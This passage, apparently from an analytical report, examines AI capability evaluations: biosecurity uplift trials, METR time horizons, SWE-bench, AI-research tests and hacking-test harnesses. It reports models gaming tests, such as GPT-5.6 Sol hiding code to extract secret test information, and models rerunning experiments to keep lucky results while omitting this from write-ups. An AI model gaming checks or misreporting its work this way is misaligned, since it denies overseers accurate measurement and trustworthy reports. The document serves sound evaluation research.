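Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. That ratio of 2.15 lies inside the interval they estimated, so the trial can't rule out the relative effect it was designed to detect. Because so few people finished, it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

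The trial is much more informative about the absolute completion rate. Four completions out of 77 imply a true rate between about 2% and 13% for novices with models, well below the planned 40% and below the 27% that a group of experts and professional-grade forecasters had predicted. Most novices with a mid-2025 model, eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory would fail. Someone acting alone would also have to find the laboratory and materials, which the trial provided, and join the separate tasks into one project, which it didn't require. However, a determined person could take longer than eight weeks, and if a large number of people tried, a 5% success rate would still mean that many succeeded.

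Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that biosecurity experts rely too much on inexperience to keep people from causing harm. They describe a spectrum of laboratory skills, from manual techniques that a beginner can learn in days or weeks to the judgment needed to diagnose an undocumented failure, which takes years to develop. They think the simplest routes to misuse mostly require the manual techniques. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected inexperience to make difficult. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks, so the sequence as a whole was not easy.

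The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have training. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with a basic university education in biology may gain more from a model than a complete novice, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. An expert in a neighbouring field could use one to fill gaps in their knowledge. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the models' effect on growing cells, but they had deliberately recruited people with very little experience. If the threat model is a trained biologist who needs help with an unfamiliar technique, the VCT may be more relevant than the trial, because such a person can already do the manual work.

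Participants in the trial mostly used models from the first half of 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, and that they cope better with badly worded questions. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably find more uplift, but reanalysing the old one can't show how much. Newer models also don't improve on every biology test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's latest model as highly capable in biology, but with mixed changes from earlier models and no "distinct step change".

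In a companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. This is an informed guess, but it shows why developers have adopted some biological safeguards as a precaution instead of waiting for a significant result.

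### Tests that make the model do the work

A third kind of test, in which an AI agent has to produce something usable, now falls between written questions and the eight-week trial. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models software tools and three tasks: designing DNA, getting round a safeguard on commercial DNA orders, and programming a laboratory robot. A program checked the results against fixed criteria and gave partial credit.

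The comparison experts were biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task, and their average scores on the three tasks were 33%, 22% and 20%. The best models scored 100%, 78% and 100%, and every model beat the median expert on each task it attempted. Several models refused the second task entirely, so the test did not measure whether they could do it.

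An agent that has to produce a design or a working script can't rely on the length of the answer options or on recognizing a true statement. Other shortcuts remain possible, since the agents could search the web on two of the tasks and a program marked the work. The models did best on the two tasks with well-documented methods. They may have been recalling published methods, but biologists also follow published methods, and the result is just as useful.

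Liu and colleagues addressed the grading problem most convincingly, by running the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the instructions for the robot, while a person set up the equipment, supplied photographs and passed back any error messages. All three attempts produced DNA with the correct sequence, which shows that the instructions worked, whereas a pass from a grading program could result from a loophole. However, three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37%, and the task was routine.

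The model did better in the laboratory than in the computerized version of the test, apparently because it didn't always check its own work in the simulation, while in the laboratory somebody showed it the errors. A low score on an agentic test can therefore understate what the model would do with a little human help.

On ABC-Bench, "better than the median expert" means better at doing the task in code. The benchmark turns biology tasks into programming tasks, and Liu and colleagues admit that an expert would normally do two of them with specialized design software or by hand. Some experts lost marks for programming errors, so the test may have measured their Python as much as their biology, which is a problem of construct validity in the human baseline.

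Newer tests are closer to ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data, on the grounds that tests built from the tidy figures in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of real results. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes another OpenAI test, in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so a model can neither remember the answers nor look them up, but 21 results are too few to distinguish between models of similar ability.

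Robots could also change what the 2025 trial means by taking over the manual work, which was one of the obstacles its participants faced. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026), Turner discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and operate the equipment. Using such a laboratory takes much less manual skill. But people built AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and stepped in when some of the equipment failed, and its published demonstrations handled only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. Nobody has yet tested how much further a novice would get with such a laboratory.

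## Autonomy tests whose result depends on how cheating is scored

Autonomy tests measure how much work a model can do without human guidance. Developers run them mainly because a model that could do AI research by itself might speed up the development of its successors, and some safety policies set a threshold for that ability. Most of these tests are programming tasks scored automatically, so they have much the same weaknesses as hacking tests.

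The best-known result is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Until November 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gets these times by paying professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, then taking the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If it has no reliable human time for a task, it generally uses an expert's estimate.

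A model then attempts each task about six times, and each run counts as a pass or a failure. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag possible cheating, and several people check the flagged runs before METR finalizes the scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards 0% for very long ones. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to this one:

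*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *p* is the probability that the model passes a task that takes a person time *t*. METR chooses *h* and β to make the curve match the observed passes and failures as closely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer.

The hours in an 11-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is for a person, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they pass several times faster than a person would. A model also doesn't necessarily have an even chance of passing each task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

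The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

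### Why a few long tasks can change the result

An invented example shows how sensitive the estimate can be. Suppose a test has tasks of only two lengths, one hour and 16 hours. A model passes 90% of its runs on the one-hour tasks without cheating. In 20 runs on the 16-hour tasks, it passes five honestly, fails five honestly, and cheats in the other ten, which the scoring program records as passes.

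The formula can be rewritten as log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β(log *h* − log *t*). With only two task lengths, the fitted curve goes exactly through both success rates, which is enough to work out *h*:

| Treatment of the ten cheated runs | Success rate on 16-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 5 of 20 (25%) | 6.3 hours |
| Leave out | 5 of 10 (50%) | 16 hours |
| Count as passes | 15 of 20 (75%) | 256 hours |

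The last figure is 16 times as long as the longest task in the test. If the success rate falls only from 90% to 75% between one-hour and 16-hour tasks, the curve is shallow and doesn't reach 50% until task lengths far beyond the data.

METR's suite is much larger than this, but it has few long tasks. When METR (2026) expanded the suite in January, it had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts five tasks of at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

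The horizon estimates were therefore uncertain even without much cheating. *How to game the METR plot* gives the early example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had an estimated horizon of only 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

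When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, which a model is most likely to have memorized, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell to just over seven hours. The drop came mostly from a handful of AI-research tasks. METR thinks the high scores were probably legitimate, because Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks and the model was good at similar optimization problems elsewhere.

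### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In some tasks, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows.

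| Treatment of cheated runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as passes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest would put Sol about level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

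Counting the cheated runs as failures assumes that the model could not have passed any of them honestly. That assumption can be badly wrong, as it was for Claude Opus 4.8 on Cybench. A model may be able to pass honestly but cheat because cheating is quicker.

Leaving out the cheating runs assumes that the model would have done as well on them as it did on its other runs at tasks of that length. That assumption is probably too generous if models tend to cheat when they are stuck. Leaving out these runs also meant that METR had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

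Counting runs in which the model cheated as passes assumes either that it would have passed all of them without cheating or that cheating shows the same ability as doing the task. A model that finds the answer in hidden source code has shown some skill at searching a computer, but it hasn't shown that it can write the program.

The intervals cover uncertainty from which tasks METR happened to include and from variation between runs, but not from the choice of how to score cheating. The 5-to-40-hour interval is therefore too narrow for anyone who thinks some cheated runs might have succeeded without cheating.

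The 11.3-hour estimate isn't a safe minimum. If the reviewers missed some cheating on long tasks, it is too high. Scoring cheating on short tasks as failure can also raise the estimate. In its March analysis, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, and the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. With no failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve dropped more steeply.

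METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats. An evaluator would therefore learn more from closing the loopholes and rerunning the long tasks than from any further analysis of the old runs.

### Why METR still thought the model was below Critical

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks.

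The trend makes the highest estimate, 270 hours, implausible. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons double every four months. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to about 24 hours by June and would not reach 270 hours until the second half of 2027.

The trend is also more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

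But a trend is poor evidence against a sudden jump, which is one of the things a pre-release test is supposed to detect. The benchmark scores are better evidence because they concern this particular model. They came from the model's developer, though, and METR's summary doesn't list them, so readers can't check whether they had the same problem with cheating.

OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but cautions readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

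METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's cheating was easy to see, since that suggested OpenAI would also detect worse behavior. If a later model appears to cheat less, it may be better behaved, or it may have learned to hide its cheating. If it is hiding its cheating, METR's usual method would produce a high time horizon with a plausible-looking interval, and the error would go unnoticed.

### METR's newer measures

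In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a person, each spending that amount, would improve a result equally. This measure doesn't depend on passes and failures. Agents tend to do better than people below that budget and worse above it.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that a 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labor. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000, which is small compared with what people have put into the contest.

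Shortcuts are still possible in a test without a pass mark. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the best result will appear to make progress even if no version is better than the starting program. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to improve on the starting program, but the improvement disappeared when METR reran their final versions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains.

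This sort of shortcut is easier to correct than most because rerunning the final program gives its true speed. Nobody has to decide whether the agent intended to cheat or would have succeeded without the shortcut.

METR updated the time-horizon test on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, and its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse on work that requires judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

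Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate. In the invented example, a set of 300-hour tasks would quickly show whether a horizon of 256 hours was real. Evaluators would still have to decide how to score a cheated run, and a long task gives a model more time to find a loophole. Having people judge the work makes it harder for a model to pass with something useless, but it is slow, and judges can disagree about quality.

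### SWE-bench Verified

For a long time, developers also reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. For each bug, the model gets a description and the project's code from before the fix. It passes if its repair satisfies tests it can't see.

CAISI confirmed few cases of successful cheating among the five models it checked: five passes by o4-mini with code that didn't fix the bug, and two by o3 after it looked up a newer version of the code. CAISI also saw Claude Opus 4 reading later changes in a project's history, but not the official fix for the bug it was working on. Counting all these passes as failures would lower o3's score by 0.4 percentage points and o4-mini's by one point, so the scoring of detected cheating hardly matters here, unlike for GPT-5.6 Sol.

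OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, and a search for cheating would have missed most of the reasons. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%).

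In about 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one set of tests checked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In about 26 others, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

OpenAI also found that models remembered some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description for some of the tasks. OpenAI published examples but not a count. GPT-5 had access to the answers while it asked the questions, although a second model checked that it had not revealed too much.

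The two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a detail that isn't in the description, a model usually can't supply it just by understanding the bug, but it can if it remembers the original fix. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. On one, its reasoning referred to a setting it remembered from a later version of the software.

A very high score is therefore suspicious. If nobody could solve the 82 faulty tasks from the description alone, a model that didn't cheat could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score when OpenAI wrote was 80.9%. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, later reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview and called the benchmark a reliable proxy for coding ability. To score that high on all 500 tasks, the model would have had to pass about 50 of the faulty ones.

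Memory is one explanation, but some of the tasks classed as faulty may just be very difficult, and a strong model might guess a function's name from the project's conventions. Mythos Preview may well be an excellent programmer, but its last ten points on this test are weak evidence of that.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, another test in which it had found fewer and milder signs of memorization. It later audited that test too and now estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the older test "Flawed". OpenAI tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, so errors in these tests can affect decisions about safeguards as well as advertising.

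### Asking models to do AI research

Fixing bugs is only part of AI research, so evaluators have also built tests of the research itself. In many of these tests, the agent's task is still to raise a score on a fixed measure, and agents have found shortcuts there too. In PostTrainBench, agents train small language models to do better on standard tests. *ImportAI 449* reports that some agents used the test questions as training data.

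Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a training method that beats a strong existing one. Epoch compares the agent's gain with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method human researchers had recently published that trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access.

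*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, while Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Even Sol's improvement seems to have come from copying older methods.

Sol's result also depended on the scoring. Owen and Bye say a generous assessment would have given it 35%. But its method made training much slower, and it got only 15% when they compared results after similar amounts of time and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed.

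Both models had also rerun nearly identical experiments and kept the lucky results. If the scores of such runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the true level. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable 5 barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all.

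Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, could recall SDPO from their training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper. Memorizing a method can therefore spoil a test of invention without being enough to pass it, because getting the method to work also takes skill.

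The test is hard, which may make the models look worse than they are. SDPO is a published success, and most human research ideas never get that far. A typical researcher with the same 3,000 hours of computing might also have achieved very little. Epoch's result is good evidence that these models could not reliably replace the best human research, but weaker evidence of how they compare with an ordinary researcher. The result also rests on a single invention.

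### Letting the original researchers judge

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, replaced the automatic score with human grading. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade its work. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent could not have memorized the findings or looked them up. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, paid computing time and web access.

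The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. The researchers rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

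Kirgis and colleagues looked for cheating and found no significant instances. If anything, the agents were quick to abandon exciting claims in favour of negative results. Epoch saw very different behaviour. The models were different, so the comparison can't show why, but one plausible reason is that an agent judged by an expert has no numerical score to raise by rerunning an experiment.

This kind of test has its own weaknesses. The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, and there were only two papers. To check whether a better model or harness would have changed the outcome, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

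That repeat and Epoch's test support METR's June judgment that Sol could not fully automate AI research. They are better evidence for it than any of the three time horizons because neither result depends on what Sol would have done without cheating. Both could still underestimate what Sol can do with better tools or more attempts, and developers have since released stronger models.

A model that can't do research alone may still help people do it much faster. According to Newsroom America, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

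An experiment can measure the same kind of help more openly. In a pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They spent eight hours making a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared only these two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

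## What the harness adds to a score

A hacking or programming test measures a model together with its harness, the software that runs the model's commands and shows it the results. In a 2024 comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved half of a set of hacking challenges in one harness and 93% of them in another, although it had fewer attempts in the second.

### What a harness supplies

A harness gives a model tools and a memory of its earlier work. It may also prompt the model to plan before acting, or run the whole task several times and select the best answer. If any of these parts works poorly, the model can fail a test even though it has the skill the test is meant to measure.

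The GPT-4o comparison in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) used InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 challenges from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students. The baseline harness showed the model only its last five actions, cut every output to 500 characters, and stopped after ten actions. Agents often found the flag but reached the action limit before they could submit it. These runs counted as failures to hack, even though the model had solved the challenge.

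### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Repeating the task is the simplest way to raise a score. If a model has probability *p* of succeeding on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 10% chance per try, at least one of ten tries succeeds about 65% of the time.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 30 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% |
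| 30% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

These figures apply to a single task, so the formula doesn't work with a model's average score across tasks. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the others also averages 10%, but it still scores 10% after ten tries. Real models are somewhere in between. On the InterCode-CTF tasks that Turtayev and colleagues used, GPT-4 solved 47% in one try and 62% in ten. With a 47% chance on every task, it would have solved 99.8% of them in ten tries. Most of its failures were on tasks it was very unlikely to solve however often it tried.

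Evaluators can avoid the formula by running each task many times and counting. If three of 12 runs succeed, five of those runs picked at random will include at least one success 84% of the time. Evaluators call the average of these percentages over all tasks "pass@5".

Developers allow different numbers of tries per task, which makes their scores hard to compare. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists, for example, 12 tries in OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini and 30 in Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model with a 10% chance of solving any task on each try would score 72% with 12 tries and 96% with 30.

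### When an attacker can keep trying

A score based on many tries reflects what a real attacker could do only if failed tries do little to set the attacker back and the attacker can recognize success. Hackers often can recognize success, because they can usually tell when they have got into a system.

The first condition depends on the target. Wei and colleagues distinguish environments that an attacker can reset from those where earlier actions have lasting effects. Someone analysing a copy of a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like. A login page that locks the account after several wrong guesses allows only a few attempts, and the failures may alert the defenders. For an attack on such a page, the success rate on a single try is much more relevant than pass@30.

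Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 similarly describes attacks on web applications as more forgiving than other kinds of hacking, because attackers can test them locally and failure has milder consequences, so a model with only a moderate success rate could still be useful.

Biology tasks usually meet neither condition. For one long written virology task, Anthropic reports Opus 4.6's best score in five attempts, 0.79, just under the threshold of 0.8. A grader with a marking scheme can tell which of the five answers is best, but a novice would have to test them in a laboratory, which could take weeks for each one. Taking the best of five makes sense for ruling out a danger, because it makes an underestimate less likely, but it overstates how much help a novice would get from asking once.

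### Palisade and InterCode-CTF

Early results on InterCode-CTF show how misleading scores from a weak harness can be. The paper that introduced the test in 2023 reported that GPT-4 had solved 40 of the 100 challenges. The following year, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81, and suggested that the model had little ability to exploit software. The EnIGMA harness then reached 72 of 100. In December 2024, Turtayev and colleagues at the research group Palisade solved 81 of 85, or 95%, with what they considered a simple design.

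The rise from 29% to 95% isn't all due to the harness, because the teams used different models and left out different tasks. Palisade excluded 15 tasks, mostly because they depended on unavailable websites. If none of EnIGMA's 72 successes were among those 15, EnIGMA would have scored 85% on the rest.

Comparing results for a single model is fairer. With the baseline harness, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one try and 43 in ten tries. With Palisade's harness, it solved 79 in five tries, even when it did its own planning instead of using plans from o1-preview, a stronger model.

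Turtayev and colleagues then took their best version and changed one thing at a time. Going back to the old way of reading the model's commands lowered the score by eight tasks. Cutting the number of turns from 30 to ten lowered it by four, and removing either the planning step or the extra software packages lowered it by three. The drops of three or four tasks could be chance, and none of the changes brought the score below 83%. Much of the gain came from removing obstacles, and no single clever idea was responsible for it.

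Some of the gain in score may have come from fitting the harness to the test. The team improved the harness over several weeks while testing it on the same 85 tasks. They installed software that the models had tried to use on those tasks, along with a program popular in cryptography contests. Each addition was reasonable, and a real hacker would have the same programs. But the team kept no tasks aside to check how the final version would do on new ones.

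Turtayev and colleagues also worried about memorization. An agent told to submit flags without solving anything still got nine right, and another got a flag by visiting a website that belonged to a different task. They concluded that the models had probably seen part of the test in training but that the gains from the harness were real. That is plausible, since GPT-4o had the same memory of the test in both harnesses. However, extra turns and tries give a model more chances to submit a flag it has memorized.

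### What a small budget can buy

Wei and colleagues split 90 of the InterCode-CTF challenges into 54 for development and 36 held out for the final test. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a model with openly available weights. They asked how much an attacker could improve the agent with eight hours on one high-end chip, which cost less than $36. The agent had to improve without outside help from human experts or a stronger model.

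The starting agent solved 58% of the test challenges on one try. The best use of the budget raised that by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%. Having the model revise its own instructions after each failure worked better than trying again without changes, so pass@*k* may understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

Most of this gain was available only against targets the attacker could reset, because the agent had many tries for the improved score and only one for the 58%. An attacker with a single chance would have to improve the agent beforehand, which took more computing and produced a smaller gain. After training on its own successful runs from the development set, the agent also did somewhat better on the test challenges.

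Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep increasing the number of tries and turns until the score stops rising, and publish evidence that it has. Adding more helped less and less in their own experiments, partly because the agent tended to get stuck and repeat the same command.

### Smaller gains with newer models

More recent studies have mostly found smaller effects. Benkraouda and colleagues tested four models in one fixed harness, comparing the default instructions with three alternatives. "Ledger" had the model keep a running list of facts and hypotheses, "ReAct" had it write out its reasoning before each action, and "Reflexion" had it criticize its failed attempts.

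On the easy picoCTF challenges, the choice made almost no difference. The average solve rates for the four sets of instructions were all between 85% and 88%. On the harder university-level challenges, the differences were larger:

| Model | Default | Ledger | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.3% | 55.2% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 33.9% | 46.6% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 27.1% | 45.8% | 37.3% |
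| Codex | 27.6% | 31.0% | 36.2% | 31.6% |

Picking each model's best column exaggerates the benefit. Each figure comes from a single attempt at about 60 challenges, so the highest of four noisy scores will usually beat the default by luck. ReAct is better evidence of a real effect because it raised all four models' scores, by an average of about seven points. Ledger lowered two models' scores, so an evaluator can't assume that more elaborate instructions will bring out more ability.

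Mostly the same challenges were also solved with all four sets of instructions. Of the challenges solved with at least one set, 72% were solved with all four and 10% with only one. Some of that 10% is presumably luck too, since running the default instructions four times would have produced a few challenges solved only once.

Benkraouda and colleagues then had the agents retry challenges they had failed. They raised the spending limit from $3 to $5 per challenge, raised the number of planning rounds from 30 to 50, or told a model that tended to give up to keep going. With these changes, the agents solved between 10% and 15% of the challenges they had failed, which works out to about 19 of 154. The researchers conclude that the agents lacked competence more than resources.

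Even the 10–15% may overstate the effect of the larger allowances, because the researchers didn't rerun the failed challenges with the old limits to see how many would succeed anyway. If each had a 10% chance of being solved on a second run with the old limits, luck alone would account for about 15 of the 19 successes on the rerun with larger allowances.

The study shows that these models weren't on the verge of solving the remaining challenges, since it raised the budget from $3 to $5. But that increase is small, and a criminal who expected to make thousands of dollars from an attack would spend far more, so we still don't know what the models would do with a hundred times the budget.

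Giving a model more time to reason had no consistent effect either. Opus 4.7's solve rate fell from 51.7% at the lowest reasoning setting tested to 44.8% at the highest, while GPT-5 and Codex did best at the highest setting. Opus's results differed by only a few challenges.

Results outside hacking are similar. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither of these specialized coding harnesses, sold by Anthropic and OpenAI, seemed to outperform METR's default harnesses with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. (Codex here is the harness, not the model of the same name in the table above.) One of the defaults simply lets the model act, see the result and repeat. METR had already made this comparison when the LessWrong post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that METR's time horizons had understated the best systems since May 2025 because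 METR didn't test models in Claude Code and Codex.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, presented at ICML in 2026, found that the same model's pass rates differed by at most eight percentage points between coding harnesses. However, some harnesses used up to 40 times as much text per solved task as others, which made them more expensive to run. If a test had a tight spending limit, that difference in cost could lead to a difference in scores. It would also matter to an attacker with little money.

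Palisade's much larger gain probably came from starting with such a restrictive harness. Once a model can see its own work, run ordinary tools and submit an answer in time, a better harness has less left to fix. Newer models may also need less help with planning. If so, a large gain today is more surprising than it was in 2024, and evaluators should look harder for the cause.

### A harness that doubled a score

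One of Anthropic's AI-research tests asks a model to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculations on a chip. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 made the kernel 190 times faster with the company's standard harness and 427 times faster with an experimental one.

Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup would take a human expert about eight hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. Changing the harness therefore moved the model from just below the eight-hour mark to well above the 40-hour mark. Anthropic took this as a sign of "capability overhang", meaning the model could do more than its current tools allowed.

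The next model's score gives this reading some support. Claude Mythos Preview reached 399 times with the standard harness, according to figures Anthropic published in April. Tests with the experimental harness had shown early what a slightly later model would do without it. An evaluator who looked only at the standard score would have had about two months' less warning.

But each figure is the best of many runs, so the figures are erratic. The older Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 252 times with the standard harness, more than Opus 4.6 did, but this doesn't show that the older model was better at AI research. A fair comparison of the two harnesses would need the typical result from each, with the same number of runs.

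It would also need a check for cheating. Opus 4.6 repeatedly used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel test, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the 427-fold result relied on them. It believed such problems didn't change the overall picture. For Mythos Preview, staff checked every top-scoring run by hand, so the 399-fold result is easier to trust.

The kernel test alone is also weak evidence about research ability in general. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests by then, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether three months of work on the harness and tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model was already good enough. Anthropic followed up with the five who hadn't answered "unlikely". They had either been thinking of an easier or different standard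 or became more pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic reported a final count of zero out of 16. It doesn't mention questioning the other eleven in the same way, so optimistic answers were more likely to be revised than pessimistic ones.

In the survey on Mythos Preview, one of 18 people thought the company already had such a replacement, and four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of harness work. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would also fall if it talked with the respondents, but it didn't do so. People who use a model every day know things about it that no test measures, but they can only guess how it would perform with a harness that doesn't exist yet.

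### Real ability or knowledge of the test?

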